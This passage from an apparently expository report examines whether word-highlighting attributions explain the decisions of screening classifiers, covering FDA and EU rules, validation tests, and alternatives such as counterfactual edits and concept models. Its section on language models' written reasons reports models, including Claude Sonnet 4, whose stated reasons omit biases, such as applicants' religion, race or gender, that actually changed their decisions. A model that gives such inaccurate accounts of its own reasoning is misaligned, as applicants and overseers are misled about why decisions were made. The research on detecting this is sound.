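Ghassemi and colleagues seem right that a hospital should decide whether to adopt a tool based on evidence that it works on similar patients. Sensible highlights, however many, can't replace that evidence. But if validation shows that the classifier is right about 90% of patients, the psychologist still doesn't know whether the 17-year-old is among the other 10%, and she can't find out from an untested attribution.

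### The American rule on decision support

American law takes up the same question of whether a professional can check a recommendation for herself. Software that diagnoses disease normally counts as a medical device. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support software from that definition, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exclusion in final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), software must meet four criteria to be exempt:

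1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables her to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

Many screening tools would fail the FDA's criteria before anyone considered their explanations. Software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of people reciting sentences counts as a device under the FDA's approach, so a dementia classifier that analyses voice recordings probably would too. A classifier that reads a typed transcript is more likely to meet the first criterion, but it can still fail the third if it gives a specific diagnosis. An alarm for imminent suicide risk would probably fail the fourth, because the FDA thinks professionals are unlikely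 to have time to review the basis for an urgent recommendation. The FDA also warns that people rely too heavily on automated suggestions when they are in a hurry.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating the tool's purpose and intended patients, identifying its inputs, and describing in plain language how they built and validated it. The description should cover the data and the results of clinical studies, so that a professional can judge whether they apply to her patients. The last recommendation, and the only one about the individual patient, is that the output include relevant information about the patient and identify anything unknown, such as missing or unexpected data.

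One of the FDA's examples comes close to mentioning attributions. It describes a tool, trained on 100,000 cases, that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The FDA says the tool fails the fourth criterion for three reasons: the developer has not adequately disclosed the inputs, it has not given enough detail about the development and validation data, and the professional cannot see "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". A vendor could offer IG scores as the key variables. The guidance would permit but not require this, since developers may choose their own approach, and the scores would address only one of the three failures.

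The guidance sets no test for whether the displayed variables are the ones that affected the recommendation. A tool that meets all four criteria avoids regulation as a device, so vendors have an incentive to add coloured text and argue that professionals can now review the basis for each recommendation. If the colours are unfaithful, professionals would not be reviewing the real basis, and the experiments on wrong recommendations suggest that many would not notice. An unfaithful display should therefore count against the exemption. Software that fails the criteria can still be sold as a device, so attributions are not a condition of sale in either case.

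### International principles and European device rules

In June 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency jointly published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of non-binding guiding principles. Under these principles, manufacturers should tell users what a device is for, how well it performs, and what its risks and limitations are, including known biases and ways it can fail. Manufacturers should also explain the logic behind an output when that information is available. They could use attributions to do this, but the principles do not require them, and an inaccurate attribution would do little to meet the principles' aims.

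The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, covers software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, with no exemption for software whose recommendations a doctor can review. The requirements become stricter as the possible harm from a wrong decision increases. Manufacturers must show with clinical evidence that the software performs as intended, and must warn users about its limitations and remaining risks. They do not have to explain individual outputs, so the regulation largely does not address attributions. However, a manufacturer that claims its attributions help doctors catch errors should expect to have to support that claim. The AI Act separately imposes a duty to make output interpretable.

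### What coloured words leave out

*From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026), a guide for clinicians, lists seven questions to ask before trusting an AI tool. They cover the decision the tool changes, the patients in its studies, what it predicts, what it was compared with, how it performs, what happens when it is wrong and who is accountable. Several match what regulators ask for. Clinicians cannot answer any of them from a coloured transcript.

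Performance depends on the patients. One version of Fong and colleagues' classifier correctly flagged 93% of the high-risk transcripts and correctly cleared 81% of those from healthy people. About 84% of the transcripts in the study came from people at high risk, so roughly 96% of its flags would be right in a group like that. Suppose the psychologist works in a clinic where only 10% of the people interviewed are at high risk. If the classifier made errors at the same rates there:

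share of flags that are right = (0.10 × 0.93) / (0.10 × 0.93 + 0.90 × 0.19) ≈ 0.35

About two-thirds of the flags would be false alarms. The same words in the boy's transcript would be highlighted in either place, because an attribution doesn't show how common the condition is.

Overall accuracy can mislead too. Hou and Wang's mortality model classified about 88% of patients correctly, but a program that predicted survival for everyone would have scored nearly 90%, because about one patient in ten died. The model was still more useful, since that program would never have identified anyone at risk. A nurse needs to know how many deaths the model misses and how many false alarms it raises, and she can't learn either from the words it highlights.

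Known failures are easier to communicate in a sentence than with a heat map. The warning "This model overestimates pneumonia in patients over 80" might have helped the participants in Jabbour and colleagues' study more than a heat map highlighting a bone, although the study did not test this. Developers can find such a fault by measuring errors separately for each patient group.

Attributions also don't show how uncertain a prediction is. Suppose a crisis service's model gives a chat a probability of 0.22, just above the threshold of 0.20. If the developers retrain it four times and get 0.05, 0.12, 0.31 and 0.44, the counsellor should treat the referral as very uncertain. If they get 0.21, 0.22, 0.22 and 0.23, the result is stable. IG explains only the original 0.22, so it could give the same scores in both cases. Even a stable probability may be wrong, and only follow-up of similar chats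 can show whether about 22% of those young people were in danger.

Some of the uncertainty comes from information missing from the chat. If the counsellor never asked about a suicide plan, there is no answer to highlight. The clinicians in Toronto wanted to know when a model lacked part of a patient's history, and the FDA recommends pointing out missing data, but a display that scores only the words present cannot show what is missing.

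The psychologist also needs a clinical reason for her decision. If the display highlights "voices", she has to find out whether the boy hears voices when he is alone, was describing a film or was complaining about his neighbours. The highlight may be a useful prompt to reread that part of the interview, but the reason for assessing him or sending him home has to come from what he tells her when she asks.

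## How an attribution could be validated, and what could replace it

A psychologist or loan officer cannot test an attribution on her own, so the developer should have to supply evidence before anyone relies on it. There is no standard for what that evidence must be. The following is a proposed validation file that a developer could submit for one screening tool.

### A validation file

| Item in the file | Failure it would detect | Failure it would miss |
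|---|---|---|
| The exact question the scores answer | A display that promises more than the method measures | Wrong answers to a well-defined question |
| Method, baseline, output and reduction, fixed before testing | A developer who tries many settings and reports the best | A poor choice made in advance |
| Planted-shortcut test on a model with the same architecture | A method that overlooks a feature the model certainly uses | Cues spread through a text, and real shortcuts in the deployed model |
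| Removal test, with random scores and an untrained copy as controls | Highlights no better than chance, or unrelated to what the model learned about the task | Evidence that the text repeats |
| Agreement across training runs | Reasons that depend on the random seed | A fault that recurs in every run |
| Results by patient or applicant group | Highlights that work on average but fail for some people | Failures in groups that nobody recorded |
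| Check by someone independent | Scores inflated by special training, or words missing from the display | Anything the evaluator cannot access or does not think to test |

Validation starts with the question the attribution is meant to answer, because the choice of tests depends on it. "Which words mattered?" is too vague to test, but a developer could test whether hiding the highlighted tenth of the words would lower the output more than hiding another tenth. No complete and linear method can guarantee the right answer for every model, but a test can measure how often Integrated Gradients (IG) gives the right answer for the screening model.

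The removal test is more convincing if the developer has trained the model to accept masked words. Generative models usually have no mask symbol. For these, Madsen and colleagues suggest adding masks in further training or, if the model follows instructions, telling it that some of the text is redacted. They leave both ideas to future work.

Results for each group matter because an average can hide a failure in one of them. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, tested six attribution methods on five language models. Most of their texts were pairs of sentences that differed only in gendered words, such as "he" and "she", and the rest were short descriptions of criminal defendants. They compared how faithful, simple and stable the explanations were for male and female texts. Of 5,040 comparisons, 72% showed a statistically significant difference, and 55%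 showed a difference of at least a fifth of a standard deviation. Differences of that size appeared in 49% of comparisons for IG, the lowest share of the six methods, and in 60% for IG multiplied by the input, the highest. By contrast, *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) reported that IG and SHAP were more likely than other methods to show group differences. Because the findings on IG conflict, a developer cannot rely on a method's reputation to choose a fair one.

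A gap between groups can also come from the model. Suppose a classifier that predicts gender looks for female words and answers "male" when it finds none. Masking "she" would change its output, but masking words in a male sentence never would, so the removal scores would differ by gender under any attribution method. Dhaini and colleagues found gaps even in models they trained from scratch on balanced data, and concluded that the attribution methods contribute to them. But those models could still have learned a one-sided rule like this. The file should therefore also give the score for random words in each group.

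### How the file compares with the reporting checklist

The nearest published equivalent is a ten-item checklist that Sarpong and Commey offer to authors and reviewers. They call it a proposal, not a standard that the research community has approved. Its first seven items cover how someone calculated the scores:

1. The model and the output explained.
2. What counts as a feature, and how the display alters the scores.
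3. The baseline.
4. What it means for a feature to be absent.
5. The path or sampling method.
6. The axioms the method satisfies.
7. The approximation error and any random variation.

The last three cover the evidence: a check with randomised weights or labels, at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and the known ways the method can fail in that setting.

The checklist covers the calculation more thoroughly than the proposed file does. Its second item is whether anyone normalised, clipped or recoloured the scores, and the answer would expose software that stretches tiny scores to fill the colour scale. A developer could use the first seven items to write the second part of the file.

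It requires less evidence. It does not require a planted shortcut, retrained models, results by group, an outside evaluator or settings that the developer fixes in advance, and it sets no pass marks. In one of their two examples of a compliant report, Sarpong and Commey give an insertion score of 0.74 for IG on an image classifier but no score for a random ranking, so a reader cannot tell whether 0.74 is good. These lighter requirements suit their purpose, which is to let other researchers reproduce and interpret an attribution. A clinic also has to decide whether the attributions are good enough to use, and a paper could complete all ten items while truthfully reporting that its attributions were useless.

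### A worked file

Suppose a memory clinic is considering a classifier that reads referral letters from family doctors. The clinic would offer an early appointment to any patient whose letter the classifier gives at least a 0.60 probability of being urgent. The vendor wants to highlight the 10% of words with the highest IG scores to show the clinic's doctors why the classifier rated a letter as urgent.

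The vendor's file reports a test of whether masking the highlighted words lowers the probability more than masking other words. Before testing, the vendor chose a baseline of mask symbols, the logit for "urgent", 200 steps and the signed sum. It trained the model to accept masks, then ran the test on 1,000 new letters that the model rated urgent. Masking the highlighted words lowered the probability by 0.21 on average, and masking random words lowered it by 0.06, a difference of 0.15.

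There are no agreed pass marks for these tests. The requirements below are illustrative, and the results are invented:

| Test | Requirement | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision for one planted code | At least 0.90 | 0.94 | Pass |
| Precision for two codes whose order gives the label | At least 0.80 | 0.61 | Fail |
| Average lead over random words | At least 0.10 | 0.15 | Pass |
| Same lead on an untrained copy | At most 0.05 | 0.02 | Pass |
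| Share of letters in which the highlights beat random words | At least 90% | 71% | Fail |
| Overlap of highlights between training runs | At least 60% | 54% | Fail |
| Lead for patients who need an interpreter | At least 0.10 | 0.04 | Fail |
| Lead found by an independent evaluator on other letters | At least 0.10 | 0.14 | Pass |

The highlighted words' average lead over random words shows that the highlights contain information about this model. But a doctor reads one letter at a time, and in 29% of letters the highlighted words mattered no more than random ones. Even where they mattered more, hiding them might not have changed the decision. Suppose hiding them took the probability below 0.60 in only 38% of the letters. For the other 62%, the clinic could not say that the patient got an early appointment because of those words.

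The interpreter result would be easy to miss because the average still looks good. Only 120 of the 1,000 letters mention an interpreter, and the lead for the other 880 is 0.165. The estimate from 120 letters is rough, but the plausible range for the true lead, from slightly below zero to 0.09, is entirely below the requirement.

The clinic cannot present the highlights as general signs of dementia because they overlap little between training runs, though this does not make them unfaithful. The evaluator also finds that the display omits letterheads, which contain the highest-scored word in 8% of letters, perhaps because some surgeries refer patients later than others.

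The clinic should restrict the explanation to its audit team, which can use the scores, with letterheads restored, to look for patterns across many letters. Doctors and patients should not be shown the scores as the reason for a decision. The clinic should have rejected the explanation if the untrained copy had shown the same lead, or if the evaluator had been unable to reproduce the vendor's result. It could have accepted the display for doctors if the results for single letters and for interpreter patients had also passed, but only as an answer to the question in the file.

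### Editing the text and running the model again

The clinic could give its doctors something more useful by running the model again on an edited copy of each letter. A statement such as "Without the paragraph about getting lost, the probability would have been 0.41 instead of 0.72" directly describes what the model does, and producing it requires no baseline, path or access to gradients. A doctor can also request the edit that interests her.

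As in a removal test, someone must choose what replaces the paragraph, and the doctor has to edit every mention of getting lost. A second language model can write a natural replacement, but Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh warn that this takes a lot of computation for long texts. A generative model can give different answers to the same text, so the doctor should also rerun the unedited letter before concluding that the edit changed the answer.

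Developers can use the same method to look for patterns. Suppose an employer runs 1,000 covering letters with and without "Ref. B". The model rejects 46 only when the line is present and 14 only when it is absent, and its decision on the other 940 does not change. McNemar's test uses only the letters whose decision changed:

(46 − 14)² / (46 + 14) = 17.1

If the line made no difference, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time, so 17.1 is strong evidence of an effect. An employer that tested 100 features would need a higher threshold, about 12.1, to keep the overall risk of any false alarm at 5%. The line raises the rejection rate by 3.2 percentage points.

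Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this search for seven language models that screened job applicants, loan applications or university applicants. One language model read 30 applications, suggested features that might affect decisions, and gave instructions for adding and removing each one. The researchers ran the screening model on both versions of each application and compared the decisions using McNemar's test, and they stopped testing a feature early once its result was clear. They found effects that earlier manual studies had identified, such as those of gender and race, and new ones, including those of Spanish fluency and formal writing. In the hiring task, features that the models did not mention in their written reasons had effects of about 3 to 5 percentage points.

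A full test of one feature on 2,500 loan applications takes 5,000 runs of the screening model, plus the work of writing and checking the edits. Stopping early saved about a third. The search can only test features proposed by a person or a model. An edit can also change more than intended, as when the generator gave a Hindu affiliation to an applicant with a Hispanic name.

The queries must also match how the employer uses the model. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that simple instructions against bias worked in controlled tests but failed when the prompt included realistic details, such as the company's name and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between racial or gender groups.

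The number of model runs needed for a test rises steeply when features have to vary together. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* calculates how many runs are needed to detect whether small changes to some numerical features can change the output, assuming a limit on how sharply the output can change. In its example, a 90% chance of detecting an effect that involves ten features takes roughly 20,000 runs. By the same formula, five runs would be enough for one feature. For a letter, the clinic can test the few edits that a doctor or patient asks about, but not every combination of words.

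### Models simple enough to read

A developer could instead build a model that people can read without a separate explanation. Rudin urged this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). For text, the usual candidate is a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order apart from short phrases. It gives each word or phrase a fixed coefficient and computes:

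output = constant + Σ (coefficient × weight of the phrase in this text)

The weight is higher for phrases that are frequent in this text but rare in others. Each term in the sum is a faithful score for that phrase, because the model computes its output by adding those terms. IG with a zero baseline would give the same scores.

Şerbetci, Blüher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining care need assessment surveys*, compared such a classifier with a German medical version of BERT on 72,680 applications for long-term care benefits. Both models read assessors' notes and predicted the level of care need, overall and in six areas of life such as mobility. These are the F1 scores, in percent:

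| Task | Bag of words | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all seven tasks, three levels | 76.1 | 80.8 |
| Average of all seven tasks, every level | 58.9 | 65.4 |
| Overall care need, three levels | 79.6 | 85.3 |
| Overall care need, every level | 57.6 | 71.7 |

The simple model scores about 5 to 14 points lower than BERT, depending on how fine a distinction the user needs. BERT's advantage also depended on processing the whole text. A version that processed only the first 512 tokens averaged 50.1 across the seven tasks with every level, well below the bag of words.

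BERT's explanations looked better than they were. One of the researchers judged the top phrases for each task and found that 87% of those from IG were relevant and in the right area of life, compared with 75% for the best bag-of-words list. But when the researchers removed words in the order of a similar IG ranking, combined across documents, BERT's output changed about as much as when they removed words in random order. Şerbetci and colleagues wanted to learn from past assessments and do not aim to automate them. An agency that did would have to decide whether BERT's advantage of 5 to 14 F1 points matters more than having reasons it can check.

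Even a readable model can be misleading. If two phrases nearly always occur together, training may split the weight between their coefficients almost arbitrarily. Deleting "memory" also removes "short-term memory", so the deletion can change the sum by more than the word's own term. The full list of phrases may be far too long for anyone to read, but a developer can sort it by coefficient, and a phrase such as "Ref. B" with a large coefficient would be near the top.

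### Decisions from an extracted passage

Another design uses two models. The first selects a short passage from the letter, and the second makes the decision from that passage alone. If the passage is "She got lost on the way home twice in March", nothing else in the letter can have affected the second model directly. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh note that some researchers call such explanations "faithful by construction".

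The description fits only the second model. The first processes the whole letter, and its choice of passage may depend on a shortcut. If it picks an alarming sentence whenever a certain letterhead appears, the letterhead has decided the outcome, but the doctor sees only the sentence. When developers train the two models together, the first may learn to encode the decision in its choice of passage, for instance by picking passages with a full stop for urgent letters. Developers therefore have to test the first model too, for example by changing the letterhead and checking whether the passage changes.

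A short passage may leave out context such as "this has since resolved", and it cannot show a pattern that runs through a whole conversation.

### Concepts in place of words

A concept bottleneck model first estimates whether a text contains concepts that people have named, then computes its decision from those estimates alone. The memory clinic's model might look for "gets lost", "repeats questions" and "recent head injury", and add up a weight for each. A doctor who sees that the model has wrongly detected "gets lost" can switch that concept off and see how the probability changes, which she could not do with a coloured word.

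*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with 705 people in two studies. In the first, participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, with help from a model that was right on eight out of ten. The model used six concepts, such as time pressure and a request to reply. Participants were right 76% of the time alone, 81% when they saw only the model's answer, and 83% when they also saw the concepts, whether or not they could change them. The differences between the three kinds of help were not significant. But when the model was wrong, participants who could see but not change the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer.

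That 13-point gain is encouraging, because heat maps and written explanations have mostly failed to help clinicians catch a model's errors. But it was only just statistically significant, and the participants were members of the public reading emails. In the second study, people had to tell two species of sparrow apart. Across both studies, Bogani and colleagues found that concepts improved accuracy only when people found the task difficult, could easily identify the concepts, and actively used the controls.

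Concepts also take more work to set up. To train the email model's concept detectors, Bogani and colleagues used 6,384 labels marking whether a concept was present. According to *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), many existing methods rely on a fixed list of concepts or on suggestions from a language model. *ClinStructor* (2025) describes a method in which a language model extracts concepts, a simple model learns from them, and the texts with the largest errors provide more concepts for the next round. Repeating these steps takes a lot of resources, and the method's developers tested it only on simple tasks with about 250 examples.

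A short list of concepts discards much of what a text contains. *ShifaMind* (2026), which presents a model for assigning diagnosis codes, notes that developers can keep more information by representing each concept with many numbers instead of one, but this makes the concepts harder for people to inspect. The concept detectors are usually neural networks themselves, so the display can show that the model detected "gets lost" without showing why. A detector might respond to the letterhead of a surgery that sends many such patients. The clinic would have to check the detectors against doctors' labels and test them with edited letters.

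### Reasons written by a language model

A language model that screens applicants can also write its reasons in plain sentences. This takes almost no extra effort and gives the kind of explanation clinicians prefer, but a fluent reason may have little to do with the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such reasons are unlikely to come from introspection, and that a faithful explanation would require separating the decision from the writing of the explanation. It also argues that existing faithfulness tests may not suit written reasons, partly because the same model can give different reasons on different runs.

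Arcuschin and colleagues found clear cases where a model's stated reasons omitted a factor that had affected its decision. When Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, judged 2,500 loan applications, adding a sentence about belonging to a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. When the decision changed, only 12.4% of responses cited religion. In one pair with identical finances, the model called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in one version and said creditworthiness outweighed it in the other. An applicant who read the refusal would have tried to reduce her debts. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* likewise found that racial and gender biases in hiring did not show in the models' written reasoning.

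A model's explanation is easier to test when the model has to give it as an edit to the text. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models to make the smallest change to a text that would reverse their own decision, then gave each model its edited text to classify. If the decision did not change, the explanation was wrong. The models had between 1 billion and more than 70 billion parameters, and they judged film reviews or whether one sentence follows from another. The share of successful edits was 12 percentage points higher for each doubling in model size.

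Asking a model to identify its reasons before editing made the edits smaller and closer to the passages that people had marked, but the edits reversed the decision less often. A developer who chose the prompt by how sensible the edits looked would have picked the less faithful one. Even a successful edit shows only one change that would have been enough to reverse the decision. For example, a model could reverse a rejection by adding "I have a doctorate" to a covering letter, without revealing that "Ref. B" had caused the rejection.

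Developers may be able to train models to give better reasons. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that inserts a factor into a prompt and checks whether the decision changes. It then rewards the model for mentioning the factor if it changed the decision, and for leaving it out if it did not. A model that listed every possible factor would therefore earn no reward for those that had no effect. But the rewards cover only the factors that developers insert, so the clinic would still need to test whether the training also improves the reasons given for its own letters. For now, the safest way to use a written reason is to check it by editing the letter and seeing whether the decision changes.

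### What attributions are still good for

An attribution that fails to explain the decision about one person can still give a developer something to investigate, such as the word "okay" in the dementia study or a surgery's letterhead in the clinic's referrals. If the attribution is wrong, the developer loses an hour, but an applicant who was given it as a reason could spend a year trying to fix the wrong thing.

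Attributions can also make direct queries practical by narrowing down which words to test. A 300-word letter has 44,850 possible pairs of words to remove, which is too many to test routinely, but the 20 words with the highest scores form only 190 pairs. The developer can test all 190 in seconds on a small classifier. If removing a pair reverses the decision, that finding holds even if the scores that led her to it are unreliable. If no pair reverses it, she has learned much less, because the words that decided the case may not be among the 20.
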